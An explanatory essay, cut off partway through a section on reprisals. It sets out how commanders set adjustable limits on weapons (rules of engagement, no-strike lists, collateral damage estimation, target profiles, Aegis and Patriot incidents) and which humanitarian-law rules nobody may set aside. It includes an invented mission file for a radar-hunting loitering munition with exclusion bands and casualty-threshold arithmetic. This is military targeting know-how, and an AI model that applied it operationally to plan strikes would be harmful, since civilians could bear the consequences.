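# Rules of engagement for autonomous weapons: which limits commanders may adjust and which humanitarian law fixes

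## Rules of engagement, humanitarian law and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, once a person has switched them on, find and attack targets without anyone choosing each target, so people have to set the limits before launch. Some loitering munitions, for instance, circle over an area until their sensors detect something resembling an enemy vehicle, and then dive on it. Somebody has to decide beforehand how large an area the munition may search, for how long, and which kinds of vehicle count as targets. Somebody also has to decide which of these limits, if any, the launch crew may change.

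Armed forces already follow rules of engagement (ROE), which are limits that change from one mission to the next. They are also bound by international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and which military manuals often call the law of armed conflict or the law of war. A government can change its ROE during a campaign, but it cannot exempt its soldiers from IHL.

The United States is revising its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks if a new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use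 of force. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new deadlines in December.

### What rules of engagement are

The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* gives an early example from Bunker Hill in 1775, the order to hold fire until the men could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. Tradition credits it to William Prescott or Israel Putnam, and it counts as a rule of engagement because it set the circumstances in which infantry could use deadly force. Modern rules run to many numbered paragraphs, and armed forces generally classify the ones they use in real operations, so the fullest public guide is a model set. Four serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote it for the International Institute of Humanitarian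 Law in Sanremo, Italy, to give students and coalition partners an unclassified text to work from.

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) describes rules of engagement as setting out the circumstances and limits within which military forces may act to achieve their objectives. They authorise or restrict the use of force, the positioning of units and the use of particular capabilities. NATO's definition, which the Dutch defence ministry lawyer Boddens Hosang quotes, also covers "actions which might be construed as provocative", such as sailing close to another navy's ships. The rules do not assign missions or give tactical instructions.

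National authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an international organisation such as the United Nations does so with its members' agreement. Operations or planning staff usually draft them with a legal adviser. In some countries the rules are guidance to the forces, and in others they are lawful commands, but they are not humanitarian law. A soldier who breaks a rule stricter than the law has disobeyed his superiors but has not necessarily committed a war crime.

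Most rules of engagement combine law, policy and military considerations, and a reader cannot always tell which of these a given rule comes from. The law bars any rule that would permit an attack on a prisoner. As a matter of policy, a government may allow less harm to civilians than the law does, because it wants to keep an ally or the support of voters. A commander may forbid warning shots for operational reasons, even though a warning shot is often the gentler option. The source of a limit matters for autonomous weapons because a change in policy can properly alter limits that came from policy, but not those that came from law.

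One of the handbook's model rules illustrates this mixture of adjustable and fixed limits. Rule 30A permits "attack on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within (SPECIFY area)". The drafter of a campaign's rules fills in the area, names the country whose armed forces count as hostile, and may add a particular group or vessel. Later drafters can change these entries. A note to the same series of rules, which has no blanks to fill in, requires every such attack to comply with the law of armed conflict and lists people whom nobody may attack, including medical personnel, military chaplains and fighters who are out of the fight.

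### The order of authority

Suppose an army wants to shell an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. Humanitarian law allows the attack if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. The government may, as national policy, accept less harm than the law allows. The rules of engagement for the campaign then permit attacks on military objectives, but only in two named provinces. Two kinds of directive sit below these rules, as Tobias Vestner describes in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A targeting directive restricts which objects planners may strike and sets how far they must limit civilian damage. Here it might put the power station next to the depot on a no-strike list. A tactical directive regulates a type of mission, unit or weapon system. It might forbid the artillery to fire unless an observer can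 see the target. Boddens Hosang gives this as an example of a requirement that the law does not impose but a force may adopt for political reasons. Finally, the mission order assigns the battery to shell the depot between two and four in the morning.

Each layer in the example narrows what the one above it allowed, and none may widen it. Cole and colleagues state this principle at several levels. Policy direction supplies no legal authority for force outside the law, and rules of engagement must never permit targeting inconsistent with the law. Commanders may restrict the rules they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. A commander who finds the rules too tight must ask higher authority to change them. Higher authority can also write a rule that subordinates may use only after a named commander approves, either case by case or for a set period or area. If the rules do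 not mention an action, then under the handbook's approach commanders have no authority to take it, except in self-defence.

Mission rules generally do not limit the right of a soldier or unit to defend against an attack, though some countries let commanders restrict it. Extra restrictions on civilian harm usually apply to planned missions but not to self-defence. This matters for autonomous weapons because many of those now in service are defensive, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and a navy may treat their fire as self-defence. In practice, the layers are less separate than in the example, since a headquarters may publish its rules of engagement inside an operation order.

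American policy places autonomous weapons under the same layers of rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules for the weapon and the applicable rules of engagement. The 2012 version used the term "unintended engagement" for cases in which a weapon exceeds these limits. Its definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including civilian harm beyond what is consistent with the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A lawful strike could therefore still count as an unintended engagement if it caused more civilian harm than the rules of engagement or the commander's intent allowed.

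That leaves open what the rules for such a weapon should contain. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US military, identifies a gap in American policy on the use of autonomous weapons and proposes to fill it with guidance on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. He emphasizes the people who shape the mission's parameters before the weapon is deployed.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

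An autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This definition is close to the one that states have been negotiating in Geneva. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, explains the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or radar reflections. The weapon compares the readings with a stored pattern, the target profile, and strikes when they match.

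A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. Landmines do, with a target profile of little more than pressure on a plate. So do some loitering munitions, the close-in guns that protect ships, and the active protection systems that fire at projectiles approaching a tank. With the major exception of mines, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a person watching who can step in. A weapon supervised in this way still meets the definition. Boddens Hosang points out that an operator overseeing a close-in gun cannot intervene once it fires, except by shutting it down to prevent further shots, and he distinguishes this kind of oversight from actual control.

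For legal purposes, autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in how little the user knows at launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that the environment partly triggers the attack, so people can decide to use force further in advance than with other weapons, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. Users may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when.

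A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot picks the target, although the drone may carry the same missile as an autonomous weapon and fly itself for most of its journey. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive treats such armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon is also not autonomous just because it navigates by itself or homes in on a target that a person has already chosen.

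Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because a person decides whether to attack. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, which the Lieber Institute article describes as systems that support targeting decisions, are examples. But an operator who approves each suggestion without examining it leaves much of the choice to the software, so the distinction is less clear in practice. The directive's definitions also matter outside the armed forces. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discusses their role in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

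### The basic rules of humanitarian law

Humanitarian law comes from treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols, and from custom, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaties. Lawyers regularly raise four of its rules when discussing autonomous weapons, and parts of these rules apply regardless of any orders or emergency a government cites.

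*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Soldiers may shoot at an enemy in a trench but not at the baker who sells him bread, unless the baker starts carrying ammunition to the firing line, and then only while he is doing so. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military objectives by nature. A school is a civilian object, but its use may turn it into a military objective if a mortar team moves in. When the team leaves, the school will normally be a civilian object again, although it looks the same from the air throughout.

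*Proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An army that expects to bring down an inhabited block of flats in order to destroy one parked truck may not attack. If the target were the headquarters directing an offensive, the answer might differ, because the advantage on the other side of the comparison has grown. The law supplies no exchange rate between the two. (The word has a separate meaning in self-defence, where it concerns how much force the defender needs.)

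*Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets, to reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. For example, a pilot about to bomb a bridge might see a bus drive onto it and wait for the bus to cross. The duty lasts until the weapon can no longer be recalled, so it matters who, if anyone, is monitoring the attack until then.

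Humanitarian law forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning captured, surrendering, or defenceless through wounds, sickness or shipwreck. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands gains this protection at once, and loses it if he picks the weapon up again.

Boulanin and colleagues compare two ways lawyers read what these rules require of people. On the first reading, the law regulates effects, and armed forces may divide the work between humans and machines however they like, provided the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires humans to make certain evaluations themselves. The ICRC takes the second view, holding that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, it says, they must do so before activation, for every strike the weapon might make in the whole area and period of its operation.

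### Settings and fixed limits

A setting is a value that a commander or operator can change before or during a mission, such as the search area, the duration or the type of target. A fixed limit is one that those using the weapon in the field cannot change. A tighten-only setting falls between the two, because a commander may make it stricter but not looser than the value fixed by higher authority. If a fleet headquarters caps a weapon's search at two hours, a ship's captain could enter one hour but not three. Rules of engagement already pass down a chain of command in this way, whereas Cole and colleagues' note about medics and chaplains works as a fixed limit at every level.

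Under these definitions, the same limit can be fixed for the crew and adjustable for a minister, so anyone who calls a limit "fixed" needs to say for whom. A change can also be forbidden but still technically possible. For example, an operator may have orders never to extend the search area even though his control panel would let him do it in seconds.

There are four main positions on where the limits should lie. Some governments and military lawyers hold that existing humanitarian law, which commanders apply through rules of engagement, already provides the limits that autonomous weapons need. The ICRC and many states want a new treaty to fix certain limits for everyone, including a ban on some of these weapons. A third group wants engineers to build legal limits into the machine so that it will not fire outside them. Others argue that the law requires a human to judge each attack, and that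 no limit set in advance, whether adjustable or fixed, can replace that judgement.

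## How commanders already set limits on weapons

Armed forces have long turned general rules into specific values that a pilot, a gun crew or a missile battery can apply. A headquarters sets values such as a distance, a list of buildings or a number of expected casualties, and specifies who may change them. In some weapons, software now applies these values directly, without anyone consulting the rule at the moment of firing.

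### Numbered rules

The model rules in the Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues are arranged as a menu. Each numbered series covers one activity, and its options usually run from a ban to a general permission. For example, Rule 23A prohibits warning shots, 23C permits them for enforcing particular instructions, and 23D permits them without conditions. For every operation, drafters must choose a rule from certain series, including those on self-defence, warnings and carrying weapons, even if they choose the ban. In an armed conflict, they must also choose rules on attacking military objectives and dealing with neutrals. Boddens Hosang notes that NATO and the European Union have similar menus, with blanks to fill in for each operation.

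Some rules in the document need a named commander's approval before they can be used, and the handbook calls these "retained". A government could retain a rule so that autonomous munitions can be sent to the front but only force headquarters can permit their launch.

The American Standing Rules of Engagement, whose unclassified part dates from 2005, reverse the handbook's default. American commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless an approved measure restricts it or a senior official has reserved the decision. An American commander could therefore launch a lawful munition that the rules do not mention, while a commander following the handbook's approach could not.

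The two systems agree about changes made by subordinate commanders. American commanders may add restrictions, but they must report upwards when they restrict a measure that the defence secretary has approved. They may not give themselves a permission that the secretary has reserved. Their restrictions cannot remove a unit commander's right and obligation to defend the unit.

Air-defence units also receive a short instruction called the weapons control order. Under *weapons free*, a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at what it has positively identified as hostile, and under *weapons hold* only in self-defence or on a formal order. If an unidentified aircraft approaches and does nothing threatening, the crew may shoot it down under weapons free but must let it pass under weapons tight. The choice of order trades the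 risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft against the risk of letting an enemy through. The area air-defence commander normally sets the order for a whole region. US Army doctrine lets a local commander impose a stricter order on subordinate units, but not a more permissive one.

Rules of engagement can also prescribe how a crew must identify a target. Rule 31A in the Sanremo handbook requires identification by sight, including through binoculars or periscopes. Rule 31C lets the drafter specify a number or combination of other means, such as thermal imaging, intercepted electronic signals, flight paths and transponders that identify aircraft as friendly. Cole and colleagues wrote these rules in 2009 with human crews in mind, but the rules would apply to autonomous weapons too. A munition that homes on radar signals could not satisfy Rule 31A unless an observer had already seen the radar.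 Otherwise, a force that wanted to use one would have to request Rule 31C, with electronic signals listed as a means of identification.

### Target lists

Staffs also keep lists of particular places. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a newer edition, describes two separate lists used in American practice. The no-strike list holds places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, embassies and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas. The restricted target list holds valid military targets that forces may attack only in certain ways or with special approval. A headquarters might restrict a telephone exchange, for instance, because its own intelligence service is listening to the calls.

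The regional combatant commander, who heads all American forces in a part of the world, approves the no-strike list and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. Each entry on the restricted list records the reason for the restriction and the official who can lift it for a strike. Most no-strike entries come from the law and most restrictions come from policy, though the Joint Chiefs also allow no-strike entries that protect relations with allies or the local population.

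Even an entry that comes from the law can change. If enemy troops store weapons in a school, the combatant commander or a delegate may approve the school for attack. A hospital in military use keeps its protection until the attacker has given a warning and the enemy has ignored it. Because the list changes with the facts, even though the legal duty does not, an autonomous weapon that carries the list needs a recent copy. The Joint Chiefs told commands to use imagery no more than 90 days old when estimating harm to civilians, and allowed a waiver to 180 days if intelligence showed no sign of change. Both the imagery and the list could omit a clinic that opened last week.

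### Estimating harm to civilians

Before a planned strike, American analysts work through up to five levels of collateral damage estimation. At level 1 they draw a zone around the target, using a single radius large enough for all but a few conventional weapons in the American inventory. If the zone contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, and no special hazard such as a chemical store, they record a "low" estimate and stop. Otherwise they go on to the next level.

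Each further level shrinks the zone by restricting how the force may attack. Level 2 covers precision-guided weapons, and level 3 covers particular munitions. At level 4, the bomb must generally explode underground or inside the target building, so that the ground or the building absorbs the fragments. The zones are based on numerical thresholds. For the first three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open at the edge of the zone should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. For level 4, the blast should do less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings.

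If civilian objects remain inside the zone, the analyst estimates casualties at level 5. A target that serves both soldiers and civilians, such as a power station, always requires this level. For each affected building, the analyst multiplies the floor area by the usual number of people per square foot at that hour, then by a factor for the weapon. Suppose a house has 2,000 square feet, the usual occupancy at night is three people per 1,000 square feet, and the weapon factor is one half. The house then holds an estimated six people, and the strike would be expected to injure or kill three. The Joint Chiefs caution against presenting such an estimate as a precise count.

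The analyst then compares the estimate with the casualty threshold, which American forces called the non-combatant casualty cutoff value and which was set in the rules of engagement. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill In Syria* describes a strike at Hatra, Iraq. An official report found that the strike had breached a cutoff of zero. A strike expected to exceed the cutoff needed approval from senior military leaders, or from someone above them if it was sensitive enough.

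A casualty threshold determines who must approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Two expected deaths might be excessive for destroying one truck even if the threshold is five, and ten might be lawful for a major headquarters even if the threshold is zero. The Joint Chiefs therefore required commanders to judge separately whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A government can also raise the threshold as easily as lower it. The Pentagon removed the threshold from its doctrine in 2018, as Defense Daily reported, and officials and campaigners later discussed whether to restore it. The rest of the method remains, and an August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff still lists the instruction among its training materials.

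The method has gaps that matter for autonomous weapons. It assumes that the weapon will work as designed, and it leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers on a nearby road. It also depends on having the right target. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, operational experience indicated that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentification. An analyst can carefully estimate the harm from bombing a known building and still be wrong about who is in it. With an autonomous weapon, the analyst may not know at launch where it will hit.

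### Target profiles

People receive most of these limits in writing. Pilots, for example, carry a summary of the rules of engagement in their special instructions. Boddens Hosang argues that the classic system works for autonomous weapons, but that forces may eventually have to move from rules for operators to rules for specific weapons. In effect, this has already happened for some weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and a Stockholm research institute, reports that people can restrict where, when and for how long every existing autonomous weapon operates, and what types of target it may attack.

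The target profile, the stored pattern of sensor readings that triggers a weapon, largely determines what the weapon strikes. The British non-profit group Article 36 uses landmines to show how a profile can differ from the targets its designers intended. An anti-personnel mine may explode under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150. The army that lays them intends to hit enemy soldiers and military vehicles, but children and school buses are also heavy enough to set them off.

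A narrower profile reduces such errors but also misses some real targets. A commander can instead keep a crude profile and control the surroundings more strictly. A navy might switch on a weapon that attacks any fast, low-flying object if it has warned civilian aircraft out of the area, but using the same profile beside an airport would be reckless. Judging a target profile therefore requires knowing where and for how long the weapon will use it.

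### Aegis and Patriot

The Aegis system on American and allied warships tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and directs the ship's interceptors. Its crews write "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for the computer. For example, a statement might direct the system to engage an unidentified object if it flies below 1,000 feet at more than 600 knots and comes within 20 miles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews prepare and test these statements for the threats and civilian traffic they expect, and how the captain approves them. Crews can switch each statement on or off and choose how much the system does by itself. In its most automatic mode, it fires at objects that match a statement unless someone stops it. In the other modes, a person must act before it fires.

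Good settings do not prevent a mistaken attack when the crew misreads the display. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the shot himself rather than leaving the decision to a doctrine statement. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as an example of operators trusting an automated system too little.

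Operators of Patriot, an American land-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can choose a semi-automatic mode, in which they approve each launch, or an automatic mode, in which the system launches unless they intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like the battery's. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed the error partly on the classification criteria. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought the criteria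 should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.

Other safeguards failed along with the profile. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had a fault. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence. They still killed two allies because someone else had set the target profile too broadly, long before that night.

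On 2 April another Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. By Scharre's account, an officer at the headquarters ordered the launchers from standby to ready, thinking this would only prepare a shot while the headquarters assessed the threat. She did not realise that the system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

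A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control. That may be hard, since people are bad at monitoring automated systems for long periods. Boulanin and colleagues quote a Patriot commander who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

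### Radar-hunting munitions and Golden Horde

Aegis and Patriot defend a place against things that fly towards it. A loitering munition searches for its target, so limits on where and for how long it flies matter more. Israel's Harpy NG, which attacks air-defence radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) quotes a description in which people designate the area over which such munitions circle and the parameters that a target must match. Range limits set in advance give some control even if nobody monitors the flight. According to Boulanin and colleagues, most loitering munitions allow monitoring through a data link to the munition or other surveillance of the area.

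The US Air Force has tried loading rules of engagement into weapons. In its Golden Horde programme, bombs share information in flight and divide targets among themselves within limits set by planners. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs over a test range. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the bombs communicated with each other and detected a GPS jammer, a device that blocks satellite navigation. The jammer was not the highest-priority target under the preloaded rules, so the bombs identified two other targets instead.

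The bombs did not hit those targets either. Someone had loaded the wrong software, and the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs fell on a fail-safe location that planners had chosen beforehand. The test showed that a weapon can apply a preloaded order of priority, and that a fail-safe point can contain the effects of a fault elsewhere in the system. It is weak evidence that a weapon could recognise that a school has become a military objective or that soldiers are surrendering, because ranking known types of target on an empty range is much easier.

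### A mission file for a radar-hunting munition

An invented example shows how these practices would fit together. An army wants to fly helicopters through a valley before dawn. Intelligence officers expect two mobile air-defence radars there but do not know where they will be. A village lies at the valley's eastern end. The army plans to launch two loitering munitions, which home on radar signals and have a data link to their operators. It wants to use no more of them than necessary and to keep them away from the houses.

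| Setting | Value for this mission | Who sets it | What the launch crew may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Signals of one named type of military radar | Intelligence staff build it; the mission commander selects it from an approved library | Cancel it, but not add another |
| Area | A box 6 km by 4 km, except within 350 m of any inhabited building | Force headquarters sets the outer boundary; planners draw the box and exclusions | Shrink the box |
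| Duration | 40 minutes, ending before sunrise | Mission commander, under a one-hour cap from headquarters | Shorten it |
| Number of engagements | One per munition, two in total | Mission commander | Launch only one munition |
| Identification confidence | A match score of at least 95 out of 100, held for ten seconds | Force headquarters, on advice from the weapon's testers | Raise it |
| Casualty threshold | Zero expected civilian casualties without approval from headquarters | Government, through the rules of engagement | Nothing |
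| Abort conditions | Lost data link, navigation fault, leaving the box, time expired or operator's command; the munition then dives into a chosen empty field | Designers build in the options; planners choose the triggers and the field | Abort at any time |

The launch crew may tighten most of these settings but not loosen them. The identification score needs care because it measures how closely a signal matches the profile, while the chance of hitting the right object also depends on what else in the valley is transmitting.

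The munition cannot count civilians, so planners have to convert the casualty threshold, unlike the other limits, into something it can measure. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction gives a method for moving targets. Analysts measure the weapon's hazard radius outwards from each civilian building, and any strike inside that band would count as a high estimate. Planners can then draw a threshold of zero casualties as a boundary on a map. If the radius is 200 metres, and a truck carrying a radar might travel at 10 metres per second and cover 150 metres during the munition's 15-second dive, the planners widen the band to 350 metres.

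The conversion holds only under the conditions the planners assumed, including that the villagers would be at home before sunrise. An hour later, farmers may be in the fields, outside the protected band, and the method does not count people whose movements nobody can predict. If the headquarters lengthened the flight from 40 minutes to two hours, it would increase the expected harm without changing the casualty threshold. Anyone who may change the duration therefore also has some power over the threshold, whatever authority the table gives them.

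A change of area is certain to be stricter only if the new area lies wholly inside the old one. If a crew swapped the box for one half its size, the smaller box could still lie closer to the village. Software could easily check whether one area lies inside another, but it would be harder to check whether a replacement target profile was stricter, since a profile that excludes one kind of military radar might include a weather station.

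The crew also has to be large enough to supervise the flight. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. Two munitions with one payload each would need five people, and twenty would need 41. This is one reason armies that want large swarms are likely to rely more on values set before launch.

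Suppose one of the radars moves into the village and parks beside a house. The munition might detect the radar's signals, but it is not allowed to attack inside the excluded band, and the crew has no authority to remove the exclusion. The mission commander can ask headquarters to approve a strike. By then the staff know where the radar is, so an analyst can estimate the casualties for that house and a senior officer can decide whether to attack the radar.

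## What humanitarian law lets no one set aside

In the valley example, headquarters could approve a strike on the radar beside the house if the expected harm to civilians was not excessive, but neither headquarters nor the government could approve an attack on the family inside. Lawyers often call such limits non-derogable, a term from human rights law that needs some care when applied to humanitarian law.

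### Derogation in emergencies

Several human rights treaties let states derogate, which means suspending some of their obligations because of an emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which Gioia (2017) discusses in *International Humanitarian Law Questions before the European Court of Human Rights*, permits this in time of "war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation". A government facing invasion could use the article to ban public meetings or hold suspects for longer than usual before bringing them to court, but not to torture them, because some rights are non-derogable, meaning they stay in force throughout. The right to life is also non-derogable, except for deaths from lawful acts of war, and humanitarian law determines which acts those are.

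Humanitarian law gives states almost no way to derogate from its rules. States wrote it for war, so war cannot be a reason to suspend it. A narrow exception is Article 5 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the treaty that protects civilians in enemy hands. As the ICRC explains, a state that definitely suspects such a person of hostile activity on its own territory may withhold rights that would prejudice its security. An occupying army may stop a suspected spy or saboteur from communicating with the outside world if absolute military security requires it. In both cases, the state must still treat the suspect humanely and hold a fair trial if it prosecutes. Article 5 does not permit anyone to attack the suspect.

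The non-derogable core of humanitarian law therefore consists of the rules that no order, emergency or agreement may set aside. A government that wanted to escape one of these rules might make a deal with the enemy, plead military necessity or cite the enemy's own crimes, and the law deals with each of these separately. It would probably not declare an emergency.

### Where the core comes from

Lawyers assemble the core rules that no one may set aside from several sources, starting with clauses that the four Geneva Conventions share. Common Article 1 commits states to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances", whoever started the war. Common Article 3 covers civil wars and other conflicts that are not between states. It protects people who are taking no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. It forbids murdering them, torturing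 them or taking them hostage "at any time and in any place whatsoever".

Another shared clause lets states make special agreements that add to the Conventions, but none that reduce the rights of the people they protect. During the Second World War, the Vichy government in France let Germany turn French prisoners of war into civilian workers, who then lost the protections of prisoner status. The 1949 Conventions rule out such deals. They also bar protected people from renouncing their own rights, since a captor can easily pressure a prisoner to sign a waiver. Two armies therefore could not agree to let their autonomous weapons fire on each other's wounded, even if every soldier on both sides had consented.

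A breach by the enemy does not release a state either. Under the general law of treaties, if one party seriously breaches a treaty, the others may often suspend it. *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* gives the 1925 Geneva Gas Protocol as an example of older rules of war that worked this way. Many states joined it with a reservation that it would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it, which made it in effect a ban on using gas first. Article 60(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out suspending provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, so an army must still feed and guard its prisoners even if the enemy shoots the prisoners it holds.

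Customary law extends the core rules of humanitarian law to states that have not joined a particular treaty. When the UN General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, the International Court of Justice (1996) held that the fundamental humanitarian rules bind every state as "intransgressible principles of international customary law". The court named two cardinal principles. States must never make civilians the object of attack, which also rules out weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and they must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The rules apply to all kinds of weapons, including future ones, so being new does not exempt an autonomous weapon.

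The judges could not decide, however, whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They divided seven to seven on that part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. The passage gives commanders no discretion, and it is a weak basis for a general exception that would let a desperate state set humanitarian law aside. The court explained that it lacked the facts to decide whether every nuclear strike would break that law, and it noted that no state had claimed a freedom to ignore humanitarian limits.

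The court also left open whether these rules are peremptory, the highest rank in international law. *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defines a peremptory norm as one that the community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. Only a later norm of the same rank can change it. Derogation is broader here than in human rights treaties, because it includes contracting out of a rule in peacetime. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. A state cannot escape the norm by making a reservation, by having always objected to it, or by pleading necessity.

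In 2001 the commission reasoned that rules the court had called intransgressible could justifiably be treated as peremptory. *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion* (Škiljan, 2026) quotes the passage. The commission's 2022 conclusions end with a list of eight peremptory norms, which includes "the basic rules of international humanitarian law" alongside the prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture.

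The International Law Commission did not say which rules are basic. It explained that it had collected the eight entries from its earlier work without applying its own test to them or defining their scope. The best clue is a 2006 report in which one of its study groups equated the basic rules with the prohibition of hostilities directed at the civilian population. The ban on attacking civilians therefore has a strong claim to be peremptory. Common Article 3 gives the ban on killing prisoners and the wounded a strong claim too. The detailed duties to take precautions have a weaker claim.

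This uncertainty matters more to governments than to commanders. A state needs to know whether a rule is peremptory if it wants to enter a reservation or plead an excuse, but a commander must obey the rules of humanitarian law whether or not they are peremptory.

### Why military necessity is not a general excuse

Commanders in trouble have often argued that military need should override the rules. Saxon (2016) traces the long history of this doctrine of military necessity in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. In 1863 Francis Lieber, a law professor, drafted instructions for the Union army in the American Civil War. His code allowed soldiers to kill armed enemies and cause unavoidable harm to others. It prohibited cruelty, which it defined as inflicting suffering for its own sake or for revenge. Its definition of military necessity covered only measures that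 were lawful under the laws of war, so necessity could never justify breaking those laws.

Later law follows the same logic. States took military needs into account when they agreed on the rules. The rule of proportionality, for example, already allows attacks that kill some civilians if the military advantage is sufficient. If a commander could then plead necessity to justify killing an excessive number, the advantage would be counted twice and the rule would restrain nobody in a hard battle.

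Where states wanted an exception for military need, they wrote it into the particular rule. Under Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying army may not destroy property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Article 49 lets an occupier evacuate an area temporarily for "imperative military reasons". Governments have sometimes read these exceptions broadly. Israel has long argued that demolishing the homes of militants' families deters attacks and falls within Article 53's exception, and its Supreme Court has generally agreed. Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026) describes how the ICRC's latest commentary on the Convention rejects that reading and limits the exception to destruction that fighting requires, such as clearing a path for troops. The commentary does not bind states, but its reading fits the word "absolutely" better.

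A 1948 Nuremberg case shows the difference between a rule with an exception and one without. An American tribunal trying German generals for crimes in occupied Europe rejected military necessity as a general defence. But it acquitted one of them, Lothar Rendulic, of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway in 1944. The treaty rule on property contained an exception for necessity, and the judges accepted that he had honestly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue him, although they were not. The tribunal still convicted him on other charges.

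The rules on prisoners contain no such exception. Suppose a patrol behind enemy lines captures a soldier it can neither take along nor guard. Killing him might be safest for the patrol, since he could reveal its position. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, requires the patrol to release him and take feasible precautions for his safety.

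### Reprisals

The hardest test of the core is the belligerent reprisal, in which a state commits an act that would normally violate humanitarian law to force an enemy to stop its own violations. For example, a state whose towns are being shelled might shell the enemy's towns until the attacks end. For centuries states thought such a response could be lawful, because they had few other means of enforcing the law.

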